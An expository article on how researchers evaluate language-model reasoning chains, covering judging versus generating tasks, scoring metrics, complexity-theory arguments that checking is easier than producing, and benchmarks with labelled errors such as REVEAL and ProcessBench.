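# Evaluating reasoning chains in language models: judging supplied chains and producing new ones

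## The two tasks and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Given a problem that takes several steps, it usually writes out some of those steps before it states an answer. These written steps are called a reasoning chain, also known as a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Developers train models on these chains, users read them when deciding whether to trust an answer, and researchers treat them as evidence of how well a model reasons.

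Researchers test that ability in two ways. In the first, called judging or verifying, they give the model a finished chain and ask whether the reasoning is sound. This is a supplied chain, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the second, called producing or generating, they give the model only the problem and score the chain it writes, which is a generated chain.

### One problem, several chains

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, has a question about a bike trip that *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reprints with real model outputs. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The answer is 25 miles. Here are three chains for it:

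- A valid chain: "The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45. The first is at mile 20. The distance is 45 − 20 = 25 miles."
- A chain with an arithmetic slip: "The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 55. The first is at mile 20. The distance is 55 − 20 = 35 miles."
- A chain with a gap: "The first stop is at mile 20 and the second is 15 miles before the end. So the distance is 25 miles."

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the steps before it, and a chain is valid if all its steps are valid. Someone who checks only final answers will accept the chain with the gap, even though it leaves out the one calculation the problem is about.

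Real models make odder mistakes than these. One output in *LightReasoner* (2025) correctly reaches 25, then subtracts the first 20 miles a second time and answers 5. A Hindi chain in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) puts the second stop "after traveling 15 miles", which contradicts the problem, then computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. The final answer is right, and the paper lists the output as correct.

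### What makes a step sound

Researchers have used dozens of overlapping terms for what can be wrong with a step. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sorted them into four criteria in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*.

| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It agrees with the facts given in the problem | "His second stop came after 15 miles." |
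| Validity | It follows, without error, from what came before | "60 − 15 = 55." |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have supplied what it relies on | "Now subtract 20 from 45," where no step has produced the 45 |
| Utility | It helps in reaching the correct final answer | "60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the first stop came a third of the way in." |

The last example is true and follows from the problem, but it doesn't help the solver. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers define utility in two ways. Under the first definition, a step has utility if it belongs to a known correct solution. Under the second, utility depends on the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which researchers can estimate by having a model finish the chain many times. If 6 of 10 continuations end in 25 before a step is added and 9 of 10 do afterward, the step has raised the estimated chance by 0.3. Nobody has to read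 the step to compute this, which saves labor but also means that an invalid step can score well.

Researchers disagree about the boundary between validity and coherence. If the third step is deleted from a correct chain, Lee and Hockenmaier call the fourth step incoherent but still valid, since a reader could deduce it anyway, so the chain contains no invalid step. Other researchers are stricter. In *ProcessBench*, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a missing justification as an error, alongside mathematical, logical and conceptual mistakes. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made 228 of their flawed solutions by deleting an essential step from a good one, and they call the result invalid reasoning.

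The stricter rule suits a test better, because a chain that skips the decisive step doesn't show that its conclusion follows. But it requires someone to say which steps are decisive. Lee and Hockenmaier cite two annotation projects that used the same collection of science explanations but disagreed on whether "A part of something is present in that something" needs stating.

An automatic judge that checks one criterion well doesn't necessarily check another well. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for a range of automatic judges and found that how well a judge checked validity was strongly related to how well it checked coherence, but only weakly related to how well it checked groundedness.

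### Forms of the judging task

The simplest judgment of a supplied chain is a yes or no on the whole chain. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses this form for competition proofs. Another form is a label for every step, which is the main task in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where the proofs were written by leading models of that year. The step labels also determine a verdict on the whole chain, which is wrong if any step is wrong.

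Zheng and colleagues ask the judge for the number of the earliest faulty step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. For the chain with the slip, the correct answer is 0. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because later steps are hard to label. The step "55 − 20 = 35" is correct subtraction but uses a wrong number, so two careful people could disagree about whether to mark it wrong. Pandit and colleagues count any step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect. Under that rule the chain has two incorrect steps, whereas it has one if annotators are told to judge each step on its own.

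The remaining form is a grade on a scale. Sun and colleagues have judges grade solutions from 0 to 3 and supply six graded examples for calibration. A solution loses a point for one small calculation error and gets a 1 if its steps are correct but in a scrambled order. In the analysis, they reduce the grades to a yes or no, counting a judge as right if it gives a 3 to a flawless solution and anything lower to a flawed one. This is sensible, since two graders who both spot a flaw may still deduct different amounts for it.

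### Scoring a judge

If 80 of the 100 chains in a test are valid, a judge that accepts every chain has 80% accuracy without finding any errors.

Two separate rates expose the problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid chains that the judge accepts, here 80 of 80. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid chains that it rejects, here 0 of 20. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary mean of the two as balanced accuracy, and their harmonic mean as balanced F1:

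balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers and is zero if either is zero. The judge who accepts everything therefore scores 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. Two other judges on the same 100 chains illustrate the scale.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
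| Tosses a coin (on average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts 72 of 80 valid chains, rejects 15 of 20 invalid | 0.90 | 0.75 | 87% | 82.5% | 81.8% |

Some real judges behave much like the one in the top row. When Pandit and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, look for the first error in each proof, its balanced accuracy was 49.4% and its balanced F1 was 2.5%. These scores imply that one rate was near 98% and the other near 1%. Across the models they tested, the weaker judges tended toward passing every step.

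In most of machine learning, "F1" means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of items that should have been flagged and were). The judge who accepts everything scores 89% on that version when "valid" is the class to detect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also reports precision and recall, but with errors as the class to detect, so the same judge has a recall of zero.

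ProcessBench's "F1" is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. According to *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a judge that rejects a flawed solution gets credit only if the first step it flags is the one the experts marked. Some judges give each step a probability of being correct instead of a verdict. Researchers then pick a threshold below which a step counts as flagged, and the score depends partly on that choice.

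The wording of the request also affects scores. Pandit and colleagues had judges find the first error in two ways, by asking for its location directly and by having the judge label every step and taking the first one labeled bad. With the second method, the balanced F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. Scores from different forms of the task are therefore a poor basis for ranking judges, even when the chains are identical.

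### Scoring a generated chain

Researchers can't label a generated chain before the model writes it, so they score it afterwards. There are five main ways to do this.

By far the most common scoring method is to ignore the chain and compare the final answer with a known one, which gives a score called answer accuracy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Matching is easy to do and leaves little room for dispute, but it passes the chain with the gap and the Hindi chain with the misplaced stop. When Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those for GSM8K contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Open models from 2024 and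 earlier wrote those solutions, so the percentages may have changed since, but the share with a faulty step rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

A second way to score a generated chain is to compare it with a reference chain. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning, then matches generated steps with reference steps whose vectors are similar enough. Precision is the share of generated steps that are matched, recall is the share of reference steps that are matched, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. A variant lowers the score when the matched steps are in the wrong order.

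Comparing a chain with a single reference is unreliable because problems have more than one solution. One of the real outputs for the bike trip computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 directly, which is valid but shares almost nothing with a reference that uses mile 45 as an intermediate step. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the valid derivations for 1,379 problems about applying legal and financial rules and found an average of 192 per problem, even after excluding those with unnecessary steps. They enumerate all the remaining derivations and compare the model's chain with the full set.

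That removes the unfairness to unusual solutions, but resemblance to a reference may still not measure reasoning. Across 16 model configurations, Wu and colleagues found answer accuracies from 45% to 66%, while one measure of textual similarity to the references stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. One possible reason is that a wrong step can differ from the correct one by a single character, as "60 − 15 = 55" does from "60 − 15 = 45".

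Third, someone competent can read the chain and grade it. Experts are slow and expensive, so a language model often takes their place. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade chains from 1 to 5 on four dimensions based on Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria, with the correct answer in view, and averaged the results. The grades fell within one point of human annotators' grades 78% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a judge who always answered 3 would come within a point of every 2, 3 and 4. The correlation with the human grades, 0.73, is better evidence that the model's grades carry information. Three of the four dimensions also correlated with one another at 0.90 or above, so the model was in effect giving closer to two grades than four.

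A program can check reasoning steps that are written in a form it can process. It can redo the arithmetic, replay the calls a model made to outside tools, or pass a formal proof to a proof assistant, which is software that accepts an inference only if fixed rules permit it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends such mechanical checks wherever they are possible and treats grading by rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. But the checks cover only what someone has encoded. A calculator can catch 60 − 15 = 55, but it can't catch the error in the Hindi chain, where the arithmetic is correct but the problem is misread.

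The fifth way is a trained scorer, such as a process reward model, which learns from examples to give each step a number.

### Measurement validity and faithfulness

"Valid" has a second, unrelated use in this literature. A test has measurement validity, which Bean and colleagues call construct validity, if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A benchmark can fail because the task represents the phenomenon poorly or because the metric measures performance on the task poorly. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

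*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks of construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with geography trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, it is hard to justify calling the benchmark a measure of mathematics.

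A judging test can fail in this sense even with perfect labels. If every flawed chain ends in a wrong answer, a judge could get full marks by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, without reading any of the steps. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues built their flawed solutions to end in the right answer.

Faithfulness is a third property. A chain is faithful when it reflects the computation that led the model to its answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. A valid chain can be unfaithful. For example, a model that had memorized "25" from its training data could still write out the valid chain for the bike trip. If a model really did compute 60 − 15 = 55 and carry it forward, a chain showing that step would be faithful but invalid. Experiments are needed to find out how often models'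 chains are faithful. Some authors use the word to mean consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, and Pathak and colleagues use it to mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. A grader can assess those properties from the text alone, but assessing faithfulness in the first sense requires some access to the model, at least enough to rerun it on an altered chain.

### What each test needs

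The judging test needs labelled chains, which take a lot of human work to produce. Labelling the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, because the annotators hesitated without them. Three people labelled each chain, and up to two more did so if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the chains because no three annotators settled on the same label. The remaining labels are probably good, but they cover only cases on which experts can agree, so a judge's score is little guide to how well it judges the rest. Once the labels exist, scoring another judge only requires counting.

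Testing whether a model can produce reasoning chains doesn't require labelled chains, but it does require a judge to evaluate every new chain a model writes. Answer matching avoids this by checking only the final answer and ignoring the chain.

The judge's errors then pass into the score. If a share p of a model's chains is valid, the share that the judge accepts is

TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

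The good judge in the table accepts 90% of valid chains and rejects 75% of invalid ones. If two models produce valid chains 80% and 50% of the time, this judge accepts 77% of the first model's chains and 57.5% of the second's, so a real difference of 30 percentage points is measured as 19.5. With the judge that accepts everything, both models score 100%.

Someone who knows the two rates can solve the formula for p. But the rates depend on which model wrote the chains. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the valid steps in its own proofs and 85% of those in proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5. To correct a producing score properly, researchers therefore need the judge's rates on chains by the model they are testing, and measuring those rates requires labelled chains.

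## Theory: when checking reasoning is easier than producing it

Scoring generated chains with a judge makes sense only if judging is easier than producing. Otherwise there is little reason to expect a model that can't solve a problem to recognize a solution to it. The usual argument that checking is easier comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

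### Problems with short certificates

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try. But a program can check a supplied list of 300 names by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

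Computer scientists call such a list a certificate. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. In the official problem statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), a set of inputs L is in NP if there is a fast checking relation R and a fixed number k such that

w ∈ L if and only if some y exists with |y| ≤ |w|^k and R(w, y)

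Here w is the problem, y is the certificate, and the bars denote length. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of questions that a program can answer fast without a certificate. If P and NP were the same class, whenever a program could check solutions fast, some program could also find them fast.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, though most computer scientists believe it, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns circuits that only add and multiply, so the proofs leave P ≠ NP open.

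Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about the problems people give to language models. It would rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, however large, of the hardest NP problems. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that neural networks could still do fine on the instances people care about.

### Why prose is harder to check

A formal proof is also a certificate, because a proof assistant can check each inference against fixed rules. A reasoning chain in ordinary prose lacks several properties that make certificates easy to check.

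One is completeness. The program that checks the list of friends never has to work out a missing name, whereas a reader of prose has to fill in whatever the writer thought too obvious to include. In the bike-trip chain, filling the gap takes one subtraction. In a research proof, "it follows that" can stand for pages of argument, and finding that argument may take the same kind of search as writing the proof did. Gasarch (2026) reported in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most, perhaps all, of a batch of AI-written mathematics papers released by OpenAI in 2026 were hard to read even for experts.

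Prose also has no fixed rules about what a writer may assume, so careful annotators can disagree about whether a step is missing. Translating the chain into a formal language supplies those rules, but the translation must then be checked too. Gasarch notes that it may state a different theorem from the intended one, in which case the software will verify the wrong theorem.

Checking also depends on the judge's reliability. A program that looks up friendships makes no mistakes on individual pairs, but a judge reading prose sometimes misjudges a step, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do so. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a valid 50-step chain only 0.98^50 ≈ 36% of the time.

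If a judge solves the problem again instead of reading the chain, judging takes about as much work as producing a chain, and the judge is no help on problems it can't solve.

So the complexity argument can't establish that language models find it easier to check prose than to write it. That takes measurement.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's outputs improve when a verifier filters them. Suppose a model f writes many answers to each problem, a verifier g scores them, and someone discards the low-scoring answers or gives them less weight. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

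gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of a model's outputs, û_g is the score that g assigns, and w converts scores into weights. f[w(û_g)] denotes the model's outputs after reweighting, which makes the probability of each answer proportional to its original probability times its weight. A simple filter gives a weight of 1 to answers that score above some threshold and 0 to those below it. The generator and the verifier can be the same model.

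In their illustration, a model gives five answers to a question about babysitting wages, and three are correct. The verifier keeps three answers, two of them correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points, even though the verifier rejects a correct answer and keeps a wrong one. On a single problem, a filter like this raises accuracy whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (here two-thirds of the time against half). This condition is easy to meet, so a positive gap doesn't show that a model judges well, or that it judges better than it solves.

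A model that already gets 99% right can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room for improvement. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been given the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and then scored its own answers. They measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, so the results don't show whether the reasoning steps were valid.

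The smallest models gained nothing under nearly every scoring method, although they solved some of the problems. When models wrote an analysis before grading each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. The rate of increase may also differ between model families, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend is a weak basis for predictions about current models.

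The size of the gap depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. On GSM8K, filtering raised accuracy by 21.6 points when the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) graded answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but by 2.3 points when it graded its own. When the small model graded the large model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. In general, a fixed verifier helped less when the generator was more capable. Song and colleagues attribute this to the more capable generator's errors being harder to detect.

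There was essentially no gap on trivia questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering never added as much as one percentage point. This makes sense because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, and the answer comes with nothing else to check.

An easy checking procedure helps a model only if the model can carry it out. Checking a Sudoku solution is easy, while finding one is NP-hard for puzzles of arbitrary size, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Yet on 4-by-4 puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had gaps near zero. Only the 72-billion-parameter version benefited, going from 8.8% accuracy to about 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in pretraining but little checking of Sudoku.

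When the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

### Why a judge may be easier to learn

Checking could also be easier to learn, meaning that a model needs fewer examples to become good at it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) arrived at this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* through a puzzle about training. Developers often have pairs of outputs and a record of which one people preferred. They can train the generator directly on these preferences. Or they can first train a reward model, which scores whole outputs and so acts as a verifier, and then use its scores to train the generator on new outputs of its own.

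Training a generator through a reward model adds no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, it produces the same generator as training directly on the existing judgments. In practice, using a reward model usually works better.

Their explanation is that the verifier is often a simpler function than the generator. In their maze example, learning which routes are good only requires examples showing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall, while learning to walk the maze requires examples that establish the right direction at every cell. If training needs fewer examples to find simpler functions, a limited set of preferences may be enough to learn the verifier but not the generator. The rest of the training then only has to search among generators that are optimal for some simple verifier.

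Swamy and colleagues connect this to P and NP, since a problem in NP but outside P has a fast checker and no fast solver. It is harder to derive a claim about the number of examples from this. Developers usually build reward models and generators from the same kind of network, so there are as many possible verifiers as generators and, by a standard counting argument, neither has an advantage. Swamy and colleagues answer that large networks tend to learn simple functions even when they could represent complicated ones. Researchers have observed this many times but disagree about why.

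The experiments used text summarization, and GPT-4o chose the better summary. Training through a reward model beat direct training by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed roughly constant across different amounts of data. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator, which fits the idea that verifying can be done by a smaller model than generating.

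The researchers then changed the task so that verifying should no longer be simpler than generating. When summaries were only two words long, the lead shrank to about one point. It vanished when the score was word overlap with a human-written summary, because a verifier then has to store the reference summaries, and a model that has stored them can copy them out. The theory had predicted both results, which is good evidence for it in summarization. It is less clear how well it applies to long proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole chain, so a judge can't go by overall quality.

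### What a trained judge can guarantee

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples it takes to learn a verifier and what the learned verifier guarantees. Given a problem and the steps so far, their verifier accepts or rejects the latest step. It accepts a chain if it accepts every step.

In the simplest version, the training chains are independent draws from one fixed distribution, each with a correct label for its first faulty step. The learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training chains. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate will have an error rate of at most ε on new chains, provided the number of training chains is at least

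m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

The proof starts from the fact that a candidate with an error rate of at least ε judges m independent chains correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying by |H|, the number of candidates, bounds the probability that any such candidate judges all m chains correctly. The number of chains needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so even a very large set is manageable. For 2^100 candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, about 1,480 labelled chains are enough.

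However, the guarantee covers only chains from the same distribution as the training examples. It no longer applies if another model writes the chains, and using the verifier can be enough to break it. Balcan and colleagues describe a model that replaces a step when the verifier rejects it and tries again until the verifier accepts the chain. Because the model revises its chains in response to the verifier's feedback, they no longer come from the training distribution.

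They therefore define a stronger goal, that on most problems the verifier accepts no faulty chain, whoever wrote it. The problems must still come from the training distribution, and the set of possible steps must be finite. The learner also needs a "gold standard reasoner" that supplies correct chains. If each problem has only a few correct chains and the learner gets them all, it can generate its own negative examples by following a correct chain to each point and then taking every possible wrong step. It then needs the number of training problems given by the formula above.

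However, the verifier also rejects sound chains that the gold standard omits. Wu and colleagues report an average of 192 valid derivations per problem, which suggests that a complete list of sound chains will rarely be short.

If there are many correct chains and the learner sees just one at random for each problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|. For example, suppose each candidate forbids a different group of chains, and only one candidate is right. Each correct chain then eliminates only the candidate that forbids it, so learning is impractical with 2^100 candidates. If the candidates differ only in which of n axioms they permit, there are 2^n of them, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. This case fits formal reasoning better than prose, where nobody has written down the axioms.

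The same paper describes a case where checking is no easier than producing. Suppose each problem has one gold-standard chain and the verifier rejects any departure from it at once. Anyone can then produce the chain by trying possible next steps until the verifier accepts one, and repeating. With 1,000 possible steps and a ten-step solution, this takes at most 10,000 queries. Such a verifier rejects even valid steps if they don't help solve the problem, so it checks whether steps are useful as well as valid. Knowing which steps are useful is a large part of solving a problem.

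A verifier that judges only finished solutions provides much less information. Balcan and colleagues give the example of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. Checking a full assignment is quick, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can reliably find one that makes the formula true, even when exactly one exists.

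### When valid chains are rare

Even if a judge's error rates are known and stay fixed, the meaning of its approval depends on how many of the chains are valid to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid chains and 20% of invalid ones. If a share p of all chains is valid, the valid share of the accepted ones is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

| Valid chains out of 1,000 | Valid chains accepted | Invalid chains accepted | Valid share of accepted chains |
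|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

Models write fewer valid chains on harder problems, so the judge's approval is least reliable where people most need help checking. For 90% of the accepted chains in the bottom row to be valid, a judge that accepts 90% of valid chains could accept only about 0.5% of invalid ones.

Judging each chain twice would help if the two verdicts were independent. Only 4% of invalid chains would pass both times, and the valid share of passing chains in the bottom row would rise from 19% to 52%. But a model that rereads a chain may well miss the same mistake again.

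Letting the generator retry has the opposite effect. If a model can't solve a problem and submits ten different invalid chains, the judge will accept at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8^10 = 89%, again assuming independent verdicts.

### Combining weak and strong checks

One way to limit these errors is to send doubtful cases to a better judge. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems with two verifiers. The weak one needs few resources and gives each response a score W between 0 and 1. The strong one, such as a human expert, needs many more, and they treat its verdict as correct. After seeing the weak score, the system accepts the response, rejects it or sends it to the strong verifier.

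They first assume that the weak score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of responses with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. If a strong check costs 1, the expected costs of the alternatives are

accepting: (λ₁/α₀) × (1 − W)
rejecting: (λ₂/α₁) × W

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares of incorrect and correct responses, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the penalties for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The best policy always takes the cheapest option, which produces two thresholds. For example, if half of all responses are correct and the penalties are 5 and 2.5, the system should accept above 0.9, reject below 0.2 and pay for a strong check in between.

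To be useful, a weak verifier's scores must be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues call scores sharp when they are often close to 0 or 1. If 50% of responses are correct, a verifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

Their algorithm for practical use doesn't require calibration. It adjusts the two thresholds whenever the strong verifier returns a verdict. It also sends the strong verifier a small random share of the cases where the weak one is confident, since it couldn't otherwise detect the weak verifier's confident errors. The operator sets limits on the share of incorrect responses that the system accepts and the share of correct ones that it rejects. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, these limits hold for any sequence of problems, any generator and any weak verifier. The guarantee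 therefore still holds when the chains come from a new source, unlike a guarantee for a verifier that is trained once and never updated, but the system needs continued access to the strong verifier. In tests on mathematics and step-by-step puzzles, the algorithm came close to the accuracy of running the strong verifier on every response, with significantly fewer strong checks.

Rare valid chains remain a problem even with these limits. If only 5% of responses are correct, and the system accepts 5% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, 49% of the responses it accepts are correct. Raising that to 90% would again require accepting no more than about 0.5% of incorrect responses. With the same weak verifier, a stricter limit generally requires more strong checks, which could take considerable time for proofs as slow to label as those in Hard2Verify.

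## Tests with labelled errors in supplied chains

Researchers need chains whose errors they already know to measure how often a judge accepts valid chains and rejects invalid ones. They can have people mark the mistakes in chains that models wrote, or they can plant mistakes in correct chains. Chains written by models contain the mistakes that models actually make, but the people marking them don't always agree. Researchers know where they planted a mistake, though it may be unlike any that a model would make.

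### Collecting chains and labelling them

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a test built from questions that mix general knowledge with reasoning, such as how much water a school uses in a week. GPT-3 and two Google models wrote the chains. The main set has 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps.

The annotators checked logic and facts separately. For logic, they took every stated fact as true and judged only whether each step followed from the earlier ones. For facts, they compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Suppose a chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The conclusion follows, so it passes the logic check, even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

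Five people labelled each chain for each job, and their agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.46 for logical steps and 0.49 for factual ones. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains because each had at least one step on which no three of the five annotators agreed. Of the 52 disputed logical steps, 22 involved calculations or units, which might seem the easiest to settle. Steps that annotators marked as unsupported by Wikipedia were not necessarily false. The team examined 40 of them and found that 21 were true.

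Models prompted to judge the logical steps tended to call them correct. They judged whole chains better when the researchers combined the models' verdicts on individual steps than when the researchers asked for one overall verdict. For Google's PaLM 2, the average of the F1 scores for sound and flawed chains rose from 61.9% to 76.4%. Judging each step gives a model more chances to mark the chain as flawed, which helps on a set where 80% of the chains are flawed.

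Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, avoided most of the disagreement by choosing tasks where there is little to dispute, such as sorting words, doing arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. They used PaLM 2 to generate the 2,186 chains in their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake. For four of the five tasks, annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step, and their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.979. A program did most of the labelling for the fifth task, closing brackets.

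A judge had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 had the highest overall accuracy, 52.9%, when it answered yes or no for every step. It scored 39.8% when it gave one answer for the whole chain and 43.4% when it wrote an analysis before each yes or no. The best method varied by task. With written analysis, GPT-4 scored 90.7% at tracking objects that people swap, but only 10.3% on logic puzzles, where plain yes-or-no answers scored 67.7%. Across models, the more elaborate methods led to more false alarms on chains without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each extra request gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

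Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree almost perfectly. Of the 300 arithmetic chains, 255 have a final answer scored as wrong, but only 238 have a marked mistake. At least 17 chains therefore have an answer scored as wrong but no marked mistake. In each of these, either the annotators missed a mistake or the automatic comparison rejected a correct answer because of its format.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4 on all five tasks. The GPT-4 scores in their comparison, however, appear to come from the method with one answer per chain, which was GPT-4's weakest overall. The table adds its best score under any of the three methods.

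| Task | GPT-4, one answer per chain | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |

The improvement is still large on arithmetic and brackets, but it almost disappears for swapped objects. Five quite different reasoning models scored between 89% and 92% on arithmetic. They may share a weakness, but faulty labels would also limit all five to similar scores. The 17 odd chains make up nearly 6% of the arithmetic set.

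### ProcessBench and its 51.8%

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The models divided their solutions into steps very unevenly, so the researchers had another model divide them again. They also chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

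Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, 259 (51.8%) contained a faulty step. Among all 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions in the set, 759 were flawed, but that number partly reflects the set's design, in which half of the answers were wrong.

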